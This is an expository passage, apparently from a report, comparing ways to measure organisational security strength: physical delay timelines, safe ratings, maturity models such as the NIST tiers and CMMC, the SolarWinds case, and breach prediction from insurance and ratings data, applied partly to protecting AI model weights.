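EASI's results depend on the delay times that analysts enter. *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (Rivera, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) criticises the traditional way of estimating these delays, in which analysts add up task times with little regard for uncertainty, stress or the effects of doing many tasks in a row. Analysts also assume worst-case times for a highly capable attacker, which the Sandia team considers often unrealistic. According to slides from another Sandia project, *Risk Informed Timeline Development* (2022), most of the test data are the fastest times anyone achieved for a task. These practices tend to understate the delay, so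 a site's operators may spend more than they need to, but they are less likely to think the site is safe when it isn't.

### Safes rated in minutes

Safe makers can have testers measure directly how long a safe resists attack. The American testing organisation UL (2009) sorts burglary-resistant safes into classes such as TL-15 and TXTL-60X6. The letters give the means of attack: TL for tools, TR for torches and TX for explosives. The number after the hyphen is how many minutes the safe must resist. Testers attack only the door and front face in the basic classes, but they also attack the body in the X6 classes.

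The testers have considerable advantages over a burglar. According to Safe and Vault Store, an American dealer, the testers receive the safe's blueprints in advance and study them for weak points. For a 30-minute rating, they may use equipment such as picking tools, carbide drills, abrasive cutting wheels and power saws. They succeed if they open the door or make a six-square-inch hole through the safe. The clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, so a real burglary with the same tools would take longer.

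A safe's rating is a good measure of security strength in several respects. It gives a minimum time on a ratio scale, against a stated kind of attacker, and another laboratory can repeat the test. Stating the attacker matters because the outcome depends on the tools, the number of attackers and the sophistication of the attack, as ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Timed Evaluation of Forced-Entry-Resistant Systems* (2021) notes for buildings. A 30-minute rating offers no assurance against a burglar who has learned the combination, and it helps little in an empty building without an alarm. *Intrusion Detection Misconception*, an article on protecting buildings, counts a layer's delay only if the intruder is detected before breaching that layer.

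### Time-based security on computer networks

Winn Schwartau, an American security consultant, applied this reasoning to computers in the 1990s. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, offered it to practitioners and vendors as a provable model of security. Its central condition, which Schwartau restates in a later magazine article, is

P > D + R

where P is the time for which a protection holds, D is the time to detect an attack and R is the time to react. If a barrier holds for 30 minutes, for instance, and the defenders take 10 minutes to detect an attack and 15 to stop it, they have five minutes to spare.

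Nobody knows P for most software. In *Analogue Network Security*, Schwartau shows the ratings for safes and then asks whether his audience can rate their firewalls. He lists reasons not to rely on protection: vendors guarantee nothing, networks change constantly, fixes arrive slowly, and insiders make mistakes or do harm on purpose. He proposes assuming that protection is worth nothing and measuring D + R, which he calls exposure time. In his example, thieves smash a jeweller's window, the alarm takes one second and the police take two minutes, so the thieves have 121 seconds.

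A company can measure exposure time by staging an attack on itself and timing the response. The result is on a ratio scale and requires no guess about how long a firewall would hold. But the owner also needs to know how long an attack would take, because in 121 seconds a thief could empty a display case but not drill into a good safe. The test also measures detection only for attacks like the staged one, so a company that catches its own testers in five minutes might take months to notice an attacker who uses other methods.

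*First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report*, from the security firm CrowdStrike, recommends that defenders take one minute to detect an intrusion, 10 minutes to investigate it and 60 minutes to remedy it. Speed matters because of breakout time, the time between an intruder's first foothold and his movement onto another machine. CrowdStrike's *Responding to Incidents within the “Breakout Time” Window* gave an average breakout time of one hour and 58 minutes. Even if defenders complete the three steps one after another, in 71 minutes, they finish 47 minutes before the average intruder reaches another machine.

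Defenders who are ahead on average may not be ahead of every attacker, as with the guards in the EASI example. The average has also changed. Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike now puts the average breakout time at 29 minutes, so a team that used the full hour would usually be late. Breakout time also differs from the P in Schwartau's condition because it describes intruders' speed in other companies' networks, so a company can't use the average to find out how long its own barriers would hold.

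### Where the comparison with a vault fails

A physical barrier such as a thick wall takes time to cut through, even for a crew that has practised on an identical one. With software, an attacker may spend months working on his own computers to find a flaw, where the defender can't detect him, and then need only seconds to exploit it. Timeline analysis excludes those months, while a measure of the attacker's total effort includes them, so the two methods can produce very different ratings for the same defence.

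Software delays also fit EASI's bell curve poorly. Suppose a barrier holds for 600 seconds against half of all attackers and fails immediately against the other half, who have an exploit. The average delay is 300 seconds, as in the earlier example. But the guards, who take 240 seconds to respond, will almost always arrive in time against the first group and never against the second. With the same chances of detection and communication, the true probability of interruption is about 0.43, well below the 0.60 that EASI gave for a delay with the same average. Against a state attacker that is sure to have the exploit, the probability is zero.

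Detection is harder to estimate too. A fence sensor can be tested by having people climb the fence, but an intruder with an employee's password may do nothing that looks unusual. EASI also treats sensor failures as independent. Three independent sensors that each detect 60 per cent of intruders would together detect about 94 per cent. If all three miss the same 40 per cent, perhaps because they look for the same signs, the second and third add nothing. An intruder may also interfere with the alarms. *Cyber/Physical Security Vulnerability Assessment Integration* (MacDonald, Clements and colleagues, 2013) describes blended attacks, which use a cyberattack to weaken physical defences or physical access to weaken computer defences.

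The method is harder to apply to insiders, even at nuclear sites. Sandia National Laboratories warns that insiders can typically use their knowledge, access and authority to bypass some of the protection, and its course uses separate worksheets to analyse insiders acting alone. If an engineer already has permission to read the model weights, the only remaining delay is the time it takes to copy the file out, and defenders have to distinguish this copying from the engineer's ordinary work.

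A late response is also harder to remedy when model weights are stolen, because nobody can recall the copies, while police may recover stolen nuclear material. The theft is harder to notice too, since the original file stays in place, while a missing container will show up at the next stock check. Network defenders have the advantage of speed, because a program can cut off a machine in seconds while guards have to travel. But if false alarms triggered an automatic cut-off, they would interrupt service to customers, so a company may prefer to wait for a person to check.

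### Where to add delay or detection

Like the cost and time models, timeline analysis can help an owner choose between improvements even if its numbers are wrong. Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011), a training exercise about an imaginary research reactor, gives an example. The site starts with a response time of 146 seconds and a probability of interruption of 0.54. A 90-second response raises the probability to 0.88, and two more minutes of delay at the target raise it to 0.99. Adding a vibration sensor to the inner fence then leaves it at 0.99, so the owner has no reason to buy one for this path.

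The same reasoning can be applied to a theft of model weights, here with invented figures and with detection again at the end of each task:

| Task | Delay (minutes) | Probability of detection | Minutes left after the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into an office laptop | 10 | 0.2 | 210 |
| Reach the research network | 120 | 0.3 | 90 |
| Gain permission to read the weights | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Copy the weights out | 30 | 0.9 | 0 |

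If the defenders need 60 minutes to cut the attacker off, the critical detection point comes when he reaches the research network. The probability of interruption is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. Improving the alarm that watches permissions would not raise this probability, because that alarm comes too late for the defenders to cut him off. If the company first cuts its response time to 20 minutes, the alarm comes in time and the probability of interruption rises to 0.72. Raising the alarm's probability of detection from 0.5 to 0.9 would then increase the probability of interruption to 0.94.

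Suppose that the attacker has an exploit that immediately gives him permission to read the weights. With a 60-minute response, the critical detection point moves back to the laptop and the probability of interruption falls from 0.44 to 0.20. With a 20-minute response, it stays at 0.72 because the attacker still needs 30 minutes to copy the file. The company could therefore prefer the faster response without knowing whether the attacker has the exploit. It could also rely more on delays that a software flaw is less likely to remove, such as a limit on outgoing data. But these figures assume that the alarms have some chance of detecting the attacker. If his tools evade every alarm, the probability of interruption is zero whatever the response time, and the company's own drills might never reveal this.

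## Measuring strength by the maturity of an organisation's practices

A drill tests a company against the attacks its staff thought to stage. Next year's attackers will use other methods, and by then the company will have different software, new employees and probably new suppliers. Advocates of maturity models therefore ask whether the organisation reliably finds and fixes its weaknesses, whoever is on duty.

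The Idaho time-to-compromise model helps illustrate their case. In that model, a single known flaw cuts an expert's expected time to compromise a system from 21 days to 5.6. Suppose two companies have installed every available fix on the day an assessor visits. The first does this every week, while the second cleared a year's backlog for the visit and won't look again until the next one. The assessor would calculate 21 days for both, but the second company's figure will drop as soon as someone announces a flaw in its software, and will stay down for months. A maturity assessment would distinguish the two because it covers how each company installs fixes.

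This kind of assessment also requires no attack, so a hospital can undergo one without risking its service. It covers what a timed test can easily miss, such as whether anyone keeps a list of the organisation's computers and data. An AI developer making that list may discover a forgotten copy of its model weights.

### From software projects to security

In the 1980s the US Defense Department wanted to know which software contractors were likely to deliver what they promised. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which the department funded, developed the Capability Maturity Model and published it in 1991. The model has five levels. At the "initial" level, projects succeed only through the efforts of talented individuals. A "repeatable" organisation can repeat what worked on a similar project, and a "defined" one has a standard process for all its projects. A "managed"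 organisation also measures its process and products, and an "optimising" one uses the measurements to keep improving.

Security engineers backed by the US National Security Agency adapted the idea in the Systems Security Engineering Capability Maturity Model, first published in 1996. Assessors use it to determine which security tasks an organisation carries out and, separately, how well established each task is. A company that searches for flaws only when an engineer has spare time performs the task informally, which is level 1. If it schedules the searches and checks that they took place, it has reached level 2. The higher levels require a standard procedure, then numerical targets, then continuous improvement.

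The analogy with software quality is limited. Users run into bugs more or less by accident, so a process that removes nine bugs in ten usually gives them a much better product, but an attacker will look for the ones that remain.

### The four NIST tiers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, publishes a widely used Cybersecurity Framework. A 2017 executive order made it mandatory for federal agencies, while most other organisations use it voluntarily. Its core is a list of results that an organisation should aim for, grouped under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. In version 2.0, NIST (2024) also describes four tiers for how rigorously an organisation governs and manages its cybersecurity risks. The descriptions are long, but these extracts show how they progress:

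| Tier | Governance | Risks from suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Partial | The organisation applies its risk strategy ad hoc | It is generally unaware of them |
| 2, Risk Informed | Management approves practices, which may not be policy for the whole organisation | It knows of them but does not respond consistently or formally |
| 3, Repeatable | Practices are formal policy, and staff carry them out as intended and update them regularly | It acts formally, for example through written agreements, and monitors the results |
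| 4, Adaptive | Executives monitor cybersecurity risks alongside financial ones, and the budget reflects current and predicted risks | It acts consistently on real-time or near real-time information |

The third tier requires staff to follow the procedures, so an assessor can't properly award it from the documents alone. But none of the tiers specifies an attacker or a length of time. At the fourth, the organisation responds to sophisticated threats "in a timely and effective manner", which could mean ten minutes or two days. In the timeline models, that difference could determine whether an attacker steals the weights.

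NIST says the tiers should complement an organisation's method of managing risk, not replace it. It encourages an organisation to move up when its risks or legal obligations are greater, or when the reduction in risk is worth the cost, so a small firm with little to steal may reasonably stay at the second tier. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Frequently Asked Questions*, which covered the framework's first version and was last updated in 2016, said that the tiers "are not intended to be maturity levels". They were meant to help an organisation assess how well it had integrated cybersecurity with its other risk management.

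NIST will not check a company's claim to be "NIST Tier 3". According to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the current version of its Cybersecurity Framework, the agency does not certify anyone's use of the framework and has no plans for a programme to assess conformity. Organisations do not need an outside assessor. NIST also does not recommend a particular model for measuring whether the framework is effective, and leaves that to each organisation.

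Two companies at the same tier may have used different definitions of it. In a guide to using the tiers, NIST (2024) allows organisations to customise the descriptions or write their own, and says that their leaders generally choose which tier to aim for. This flexibility makes sense for a planning tool, since a bank and a shipyard need different things, but it is a serious obstacle for an outsider who wants to compare the two.

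The guide also advises organisations to select tiers overall, or for each function or category, rather than for the many narrower subcategories, because broader tiers give a better sense of their practices. However, an attacker may need only one neglected subcategory, such as the inventory of data, and a tier for the whole organisation won't show that neglect.

### How other models award a level

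Other models define their levels more precisely. The US Energy Department's Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2) grew out of work with electricity companies. The Defense Department uses its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to decide which contractors may handle certain sensitive information. The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) catalogues what companies do to secure their own software.

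Two government cybersecurity agencies have their own maturity models. The model from America's CISA covers "zero trust", an approach in which a system checks every request for access and doesn't trust users merely because they are inside the network. RAND uses this model's stages to define some of its security levels. The Australian Signals Directorate's model covers the Essential Eight, a set of specific safeguards that includes prompt patching, multifactor login and regular backups.

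| Model | Levels | How an organisation earns a level | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2M2 | 0 to 3 in each of ten domains | It performs the practices for that level and all lower levels in the domain | Usually the organisation itself |
| CMMC | 1 to 3 | It meets a fixed list of requirements | Itself at level 1, itself or an accredited firm at level 2, the government at level 3 |
| BSIMM | 1 to 3 in each of 12 practices | It carries out at least one activity of that level | Black Duck, the company that runs the model |
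| CISA's zero trust model | Four stages, from Traditional to Optimal, in each of five areas | Its safeguards match the description of the stage | Itself |
| Essential Eight | 0 to 3 | It implements all eight safeguards to that level | Itself, unless a regulator or contract requires an outsider |

A "level" means very different things in different maturity models. In C2M2, a company can't reach level 3 in a domain while neglecting that domain's basics. BSIMM's charts record a "high-water mark", the most advanced activity that assessors observed in each practice, so a company can score 3 while skipping several simpler activities. The high-water mark suits BSIMM's purpose of describing what companies do, but it would be a poor guide to what an attacker would find.

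CMMC has largely stopped measuring maturity. Its original version measured both which safeguards a contractor had and how established its practices were. The Defense Department removed the second measure when it revised the model in 2021. Level 1 now has 15 basic requirements, level 2 has 110, and level 3 adds 24 more. A contractor's level therefore mostly reflects its compliance with these requirements. One advantage is that two assessors are more likely to agree on whether a contractor uses multifactor login than on whether security is part of its culture.

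The Essential Eight comes closer to measuring security strength, because each level is designed to counter a more capable kind of attacker than the level below. According to its documentation, even level 3 will not stop attackers who are willing to invest enough time, money and effort. The scheme is also narrow, because its eight safeguards barely address bribed employees or intruders who walk into the building.

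### What an average hides

Organisations often want a single score to report to the board. Suppose an assessor rates an AI developer in ten areas on a scale from 1 to 4. The developer gets a 4 in nine areas and a 1 in the tenth, keeping track of copies of the weights. The average is (9 × 4 + 1)/10 = 3.7, which looks excellent, but an attacker could take an old copy from an unmonitored server without having to deal with the other nine areas.

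A second developer that scores 3 in every area would have a lower average, 3.0, but might be harder to attack. Averaging ranks the first developer higher because it treats nine small advantages as outweighing one large gap, which ordinal ratings can't establish.

Relying on the average can also misdirect spending. If the first developer raises its tenth area from 1 to 2, its average goes up by 0.1. The second developer would gain the same 0.1 by raising any one of its areas from 3 to 4. A manager whose bonus depends on the average has a reason to choose the cheapest improvement, even if it would barely hinder an attacker.

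Under a minimum rule, an organisation is rated at the level of its weakest area. The first developer then scores 1 and the second scores 3, and the first can raise its score only by improving in the tenth area. The rule uses only the order of the tiers, so the second developer would still come out ahead if the assessor renumbered them in the same order. However, it assumes that a 3 in one area is comparable to a 3 in another. Organisations following the Australian guidance bring all eight safeguards to one level before they aim for the next, which has much the same effect as a minimum rule.

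Using the minimum also has drawbacks. It gives the first developer the same score as a company rated 1 in all ten areas, which has far more wrong with it. It also makes the overall score depend on a single judgement. Suppose a company deserves a 4 in every area, but assessors have a 10 per cent chance of marking each area one tier too low, independently of the others. The company will score 3 overall if at least one area is marked too low, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. The same errors would lower the mean score only from 4 to 3.9 on average.

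The weakest area doesn't always decide the outcome of an attack. It matters most when an intruder can choose between routes, but if he must get through two barriers in turn, a strong second barrier can make up for a weak first one. The ten ratings alone don't show how the areas connect, so neither their average nor their minimum can account for this. Publishing all ten avoids losing information, and an analyst who knows the network can then trace the paths.

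Some official evaluations nonetheless use averages. Federal law requires an annual evaluation of each US agency's information security. At most large agencies, the inspector general, an independent watchdog inside the agency, is responsible for it. Inspectors general use five maturity levels, from "ad hoc" to "optimised", and generally regard the fourth as effective. They used to take the most common rating as the overall one, but since 2023 their guidance has relied on averages, with some room for judgement. If the invented developer's ratings came from this scale, the old method would have rated it 4, and therefore effective. Its average of 3.7 is below that level, and a minimum rule would have given it the lowest level.

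### Who does the rating

Even a well-defined maturity level is unreliable if the assessor has a reason to be generous. Defence contractors used to vouch for their own compliance with the security requirements that now make up CMMC level 2. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the contractors it examined did not consistently implement the required safeguards, including multifactor login and strong passwords. By then the department was planning the outside assessments that became CMMC.

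A company's self-reported score can be far from the correct one. Under the US Department of Defense's scoring method, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each unmet requirement, so the score can fall as low as −203. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it that the correct score was −142. The company did not update its score until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle.

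One such case can't show how often organisations overrate themselves, because the Justice Department doesn't pursue contractors whose scores are accurate. To measure the gap properly, independent assessors would have to re-examine a random sample of self-assessed organisations, soon enough that little had changed and without knowing the original scores. A second independent team would also have to examine some of them. If the two outside teams differ by a tier, a one-tier difference between a company and its auditor may be ordinary disagreement rather than inflation.

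Outside assessment also leaves some problems unsolved. Contractors choose and pay the accredited firms that certify them at CMMC level 2, so a lenient firm might attract more business. An assessor examines only the systems within the agreed scope, so a developer could earn a high level for the network that serves its customers while a copy of the weights sits on a research machine that was never assessed.

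Counting incidents could easily give the wrong answer about whether organisations at higher tiers suffer fewer breaches, because mature organisations probably notice more of their intrusions. Organisations also tend to improve their practices after a bad breach, so a researcher has to use ratings from before the incidents. Size could also distort the comparison, because large organisations may have both better practices and more determined attackers.

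The inspectors general's ratings avoid some of these difficulties. They come from outside the security team and appear every year, and agencies have a legal duty to report major incidents. But there are only about two dozen large federal agencies, and serious intrusions by foreign states are rare, so only a very strong relationship between ratings and intrusions could be distinguished from chance. Agencies also have different inspectors general, and a strict one could make a well-run agency look worse than others.

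### SolarWinds

A dispute over SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks, shows how much trouble an internal score can cause once outsiders read it. In December 2020 the company announced that attackers had hidden malicious code in updates to its Orion software, an attack known as Sunburst. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Thousands of customers had installed the updates, which the attackers used to spy on a much smaller number, including several federal agencies.

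The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy G. Brown, in October 2023. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corporation and Timothy G. Brown* (2023) announced charges of fraud and internal control failures relating to "allegedly known cybersecurity risks and vulnerabilities". A security statement on SolarWinds' website had said that the company followed the NIST framework. The complaint compared this statement with internal assessments, including poor scores for access control under the framework. It also quoted a 2019 internal presentation that called access to critical systems and data "inappropriate".

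SolarWinds argued that it had followed the framework by using it to assess itself and find its weaknesses. NIST's documents give this argument some support, since the framework is a way to describe and improve an organisation's security and sets no score that users must reach. But a customer who read that SolarWinds followed the framework could easily have taken this as an assurance that its security was good.

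In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's claims but allowed the fraud claims about the security statement to proceed. He relied on what the statement said about access controls and passwords. Those were specific claims about how the company worked, which the SEC could compare with internal records. He ruled only that the allegations were sufficient for the case to continue, not that the statement was false or the internal scores were accurate.

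No court resolved either point. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, recounts that the parties told the judge in July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle, but it never materialised. On 20 November the SEC agreed to drop the remaining claims permanently, on the sole condition that the defendants waive any claims against the government arising from the case. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the decision as an exercise of the agency's discretion that does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

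The breach of one company can't establish that poor access scores predict breaches, because many other companies may have had equally poor scores and escaped one. The attackers were also a state intelligence service that wanted to reach SolarWinds's customers, and they might have found another way in if the scores had been better.

The case bears more directly on how honest such scores are likely to be. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared the SEC's approach would "weaponize" candid internal assessments and discourage security chiefs from documenting weaknesses. A security chief who expects a rating of 1 to be quoted in court may award a 2 instead, or raise the problem only in conversation. Regulators who want to rely on maturity scores therefore have a reason to protect candid ones, perhaps by penalising false public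 statements but not low internal ratings. In the SolarWinds case, however, the SEC needed the low ratings to argue that the public statement was false.

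## Estimating the probability of a breach from data on many firms

Insurers are used to customers who describe themselves too favourably. Car insurers set prices by age, mileage and past accidents rather than testing how well each customer drives, because these facts predict claims well enough across many drivers. Cyber insurers and risk modellers want to do the same with companies. If they can predict how often companies of a certain kind suffer a loss, they don't need to observe how strong any one company's defences are. An insurer needs only the expected loss in Julisch's equation, not a separate figure for vulnerability.

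Insurers can also check their predictions against actual claims within a year. An insurer that expects 30 claims from 1,000 policies and receives 60 has good reason to think its model is wrong. The Idaho team had no such check on its time-to-compromise figures.

### FAIR

A single company can estimate its own losses with Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR. Jack Jones, an American security executive, devised the method in the 2000s, and The Open Group, a standards body, now publishes it. The analyst picks one scenario, such as criminals encrypting a hospital's records, and calculates

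loss event frequency = threat event frequency × vulnerability

expected annual loss = loss event frequency × loss magnitude

Threat event frequency is the number of attempts per year. Vulnerability is the probability that an attempt causes a loss, which the analyst can estimate by comparing the attackers' capability with the strength of the safeguards. Loss magnitude covers repairs, lost business, fines and lawsuits. Analysts usually enter each input as a range, with a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. A computer then draws a value from every range, works out the year's losses, and repeats this thousands of times.

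Suppose, with invented figures, that a company faces four attempts a year, that each has a 5 per cent chance of success, and that a successful attempt costs $2 million on average. The company should expect 0.2 losses a year, or $400,000. The simulation also shows the spread of annual losses. About 82 per cent of simulated years would have no loss. If losses vary widely around a median of $1 million, about one year in 200 would cost more than $10 million, which the board can compare with its insurance cover.

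These results are in dollars, so a company can add them up across scenarios, which it can't do with maturity tiers. But FAIR's "vulnerability" is another name for security strength against the chosen attackers, and someone still has to estimate it. If they estimate that an attack has a 5 per cent chance of success and the true chance is 10 per cent, the calculated expected loss will be half what it should be, however many years the computer simulates. Estimators can improve by practising on questions with known answers, but they get little such practice on serious breaches because a single company has so few.

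Public data on losses are also scarce, so *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) models only whether and how often incidents occur, and suggests using insurers' private records to model the size of losses. In such records, loss size varies greatly with the size of the company. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) covers 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024. Claims of at least $5 million made up 0.7 per cent of claims from companies with revenue under $2 billion and 24 per cent of claims from larger companies. An AI developer would find no comparable records of losses from stolen model weights.

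### How outsiders rate a company

Security rating firms work mostly from what they can observe over the internet and need no estimates from the companies they rate. *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings*, a 2023 report by the rating firm SecurityScorecard, describes three steps: mapping the internet addresses and domains that a company owns or uses, observing events and settings on them, and assigning scores based on those observations and their correlation with incidents.

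Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest (2019), in *Risky Business*, explain how Bitsight, another rating firm, did this in 2015. A researcher looked up a company's subsidiaries and searched public registries for its addresses, and a second researcher checked the result. Bitsight had mapped 1.8 billion addresses in this way. It then scanned them about once a month for several kinds of evidence:

- **Open services.** A server that accepts Telnet connections, which send passwords unencrypted, counts against the company. One that accepts the encrypted alternative, SSH, does not.
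- **Certificates.** These files prove a server's identity to visitors. An expired one is seldom dangerous in itself, but it suggests that nobody is keeping track.
- **Malware traffic.** A botnet is a network of infected machines that take orders from a criminal. Bitsight's supplier worked out which web domains the infected machines would try to contact, registered some of them, and recorded which addresses called in.

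Bitsight also grades patching, by how many of a company's systems have important known flaws and how quickly the company fixes them.

Estimates based on outside scans depend on knowing which company uses each IP address. *Scoring the Unscorables* (Sarabi, Karir and Liu, 2025) points out that many small and medium-sized companies have no addresses of their own because they rent space from cloud providers, which often reassign addresses between customers. Outside scans also reveal little about a company's internal network.

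### What the ratings predict

The best-known academic test is *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), by Liu, Sarabi and colleagues. They collected 258 features of organisations' networks, including badly configured servers and daily counts of addresses on blacklists for spam, phishing and scanning. They used more than 1,000 reported incidents from 2013 and 2014 as outcomes, training a program on the earlier incidents and testing whether it could forecast the later ones. At one setting, it flagged 90 per cent of the organisations that went on to have a reported incident and 10 per cent of the others. At a stricter setting, it flagged 88 per cent and 4 per cent.

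One finding by Liu and colleagues gives some support to advocates of maturity models. When they tested each group of features alone, the best predictions came from how malicious activity rose and fell over time, including how long an organisation took to clean up. They suggested that an organisation's people and processes change more slowly than the threats do.

Most of the incidents were not the kind that worries an AI developer, though. Many were defaced websites or floods of traffic that knocked sites offline, and in the largest of the three databases only 16 of about 650 were espionage. Liu and colleagues wrote that their method was not aimed at highly targeted attacks with geopolitical motives. They also believed that organisations vastly under-report incidents, so some of the "safe" organisations had probably suffered one. The US National Science Foundation and the Department of Homeland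 Security partly funded the work, and two of the authors were affiliated with QuadMetrics, a start-up that sold security ratings.

Edwards and colleagues studied a larger sample, nearly 37,000 organisations, but measured botnet infections rather than breaches. Their model explained 46 per cent of the variation in infections per employee (on a logarithmic scale). Most of that came from file sharing over BitTorrent, which had a rank correlation of 0.73 with infections. The correlations for certificate errors, risky services and the other measures were between 0.14 and 0.18 in absolute value.

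They also calculated that organisations which allow file sharing have 318 times as many infections per employee as those that don't. By their equation, that ratio applies to an organisation sharing one file per employee. Nine in ten of the organisations that shared any files shared fewer than one per 50 employees, and at that level the equation gives a ratio of about 12.

The study used data on habits and infections from the same year, so it did not test whether habits predict later infections. Bitsight also counts infections towards its rating, so the study compared some parts of the rating with another part. Bitsight supplied the data and employed one of the authors at the time.

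Insurance claims are a better outcome, since a claim usually means that a customer thought the incident serious. Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* compared Bitsight ratings at the start of each year with incidents that the insurance broker's clients reported during it. The sample was 12,000 organisations between 2018 and 2021, and 2.35 per cent had an incident in a given year. Relative to organisations rated 750 or more, the risk rose as ratings fell:

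| Bitsight rating | Risk of an incident |
|---|---|
| 750 or more | 1.0 |
| 700–750 | 1.1 |
| 650–700 | 1.5 |
| 500–650 | 3.2 |
| 300–500 | 4.8 |

Bitsight's overall rating was the fifth-best predictor of incidents, behind four of its own components, because Bitsight had given those components too little weight. Patching had the strongest correlation with incidents.

SecurityScorecard's report describes a similar test with the same broker, on about 12,000 organisations and incidents from 2019 to 2021. Seven measures predicted incidents, and the strongest was whether laptops and other devices ran up-to-date software. The report gives an overall incident rate of 3.1 per cent, although its own breakdown by company size implies about 3.9 per cent. In that breakdown, the rate was 1.6 per cent for companies with revenue under $100 million and 9.9 per cent for those above $1 billion. This roughly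 sixfold difference is larger than the one between firms with Bitsight's best and worst ratings.

Large companies have more machines to attack and more money to extort, so a rating might predict incidents partly because it reflects size. Gallagher Re's *Scanning the Horizon* (2024) separates the effects of security and size better than the other claims studies do. The reinsurance broker matched Bitsight data on 62,000 companies with more than 1,000 claims. When its model used only scan data, the fifth of companies it ranked worst were 3.17 times as likely to claim as the fifth it ranked best. Adding revenue, industry and similar facts raised the ratio to 6.93. More than half of that gap appeared only after these facts were added, though Risk & Insurance's *Correlating Cybersecurity Details with Cyber Claims Provides Risk Insights* (2024) attributed all of it to weak controls.

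Revenue remained the best single predictor, followed by the number of internet addresses. Gallagher Re also found that companies whose addresses Bitsight had mapped partly by hand were more likely to make a claim, whatever their revenue. Mapping addresses by hand is very unlikely to weaken a company's defences, but Bitsight's researchers may have given more attention to prominent companies, which also attract attackers. An insurer can use this correlation to predict claims without knowing its cause, but it isn't evidence of how strong a company's defences are.

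The brokers did the analysis without giving the rating firms access to the claims data, which is some protection against a flattering result. But neither Marsh McLennan report names an outside funder, and both brokers had commercial ties to the firms whose data they tested. Intelligent Insurer's *Marsh McLennan partners with BitSight to bolster cybersecurity* and *Gallagher Re picks BitSight to unlock cyber-modelling insights* describe partnerships with Bitsight, and SecurityScorecard (2022) announced a partnership with Marsh McLennan a year before their joint report.

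### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Sarabi and colleagues tried to work around missing addresses by examining companies' websites. Their program visits the home page and a sample of other pages and records the technologies it recognises. It found 55 technologies on the site of the genetic-testing company 23andMe, including 22 pieces of underlying software and nine visitor-tracking tools. The method got usable data from more than 95 per cent of sites, and the researchers describe the resulting breach predictions as highly accurate.

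It's less clear what these predictions measure. Protection against malicious bots is some evidence of a site's defences, but the features also include payment processors, advertising tools and delivery services. A shop that takes card payments may be a more attractive target than a firm with a one-page site, even if the two are equally well defended. The study is not an independent check on the 2015 result, since all three authors also worked on the earlier study. Two were at the University of Michigan and the third was at SignetRisk Analytics, a private company.

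*Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026) trains a model to imitate a rating firm's secret formula and predict how a particular repair would change a company's rating. These predictions can help the company raise its rating, but they do not show whether the repair makes a breach less likely. The paper notes that the meaning and validity of commercial ratings remain debated.

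Rating firms also change their formulas. Bitsight's latest revision took effect on 16 July 2026. *The 2026 Ratings Algorithm Update* explains that yearly revisions keep the rating aligned with real incidents as attackers and technology change. Bitsight reports from its own analysis that the new version correlates with breaches as well as the old one did. Marsh McLennan tested scores from 2018 to 2021, and Bitsight planned to adjust its formula partly in response, so a fair test of the current rating would need claims from after the change.

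### Why an accurate score is often wrong about one firm

Whether a program can predict breaches reliably enough to judge a single company depends on the base rate, the share of all firms that suffer a breach. The table below shows the results for 10,000 firms if the program catches 90 per cent of future victims and wrongly flags 10 per cent of other firms. The 5 and 1 per cent breach rates are invented for illustration, and the middle row uses the incident rate among Marsh McLennan's clients.

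| Firms breached in a year | Flagged and breached | Flagged but not breached | Share of flagged firms breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 2.35% | about 212 | about 977 | 18% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |

When 5 per cent of firms are breached, about two in three of the firms the program flags are false alarms. When 1 per cent are breached, about eleven in twelve are. The program flags nearly all of the victims and a tenth of the safe firms in every row, but safe firms are so much more common that the ones it flags outnumber the victims.

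Overall accuracy is a misleading measure when breaches are rare. Victims made up far less than 1 per cent of the organisations in Liu and colleagues' data, and the researchers point out that a program that called every organisation safe would be right more than 99 per cent of the time without identifying any victims.

Flagged firms are still far more likely to be breached than the rest. In the top row, the rates are 32 per cent and about 0.6 per cent. An insurer can use such flags because it needs to predict how many claims its portfolio will produce, not which firms will make them. Suppose that Bitsight's top-rated companies have a 1.5 per cent chance of an incident each year (an invented figure). By Marsh McLennan's ratio, the lowest-rated would have a 7.2 per cent chance. An insurer with 1,000 of each should expect about 15 incidents in the first group and 72 in the second, and can price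 its policies to match. Gallagher Re estimates that insurers could have cut claims as a share of premiums by 16 per cent if they had dropped the worst-ranked fifth of the companies it studied.

An insurer with many customers could predict each one's risk correctly and still face far more claims in one year than it had planned for, because incidents don't always happen independently. In July 2024, for example, a faulty software update from CrowdStrike disrupted many organisations at once, and Gallagher Re put the potential insured losses at up to $1 billion. Partly for this reason, Gallagher Re added data on which suppliers each company depends on.

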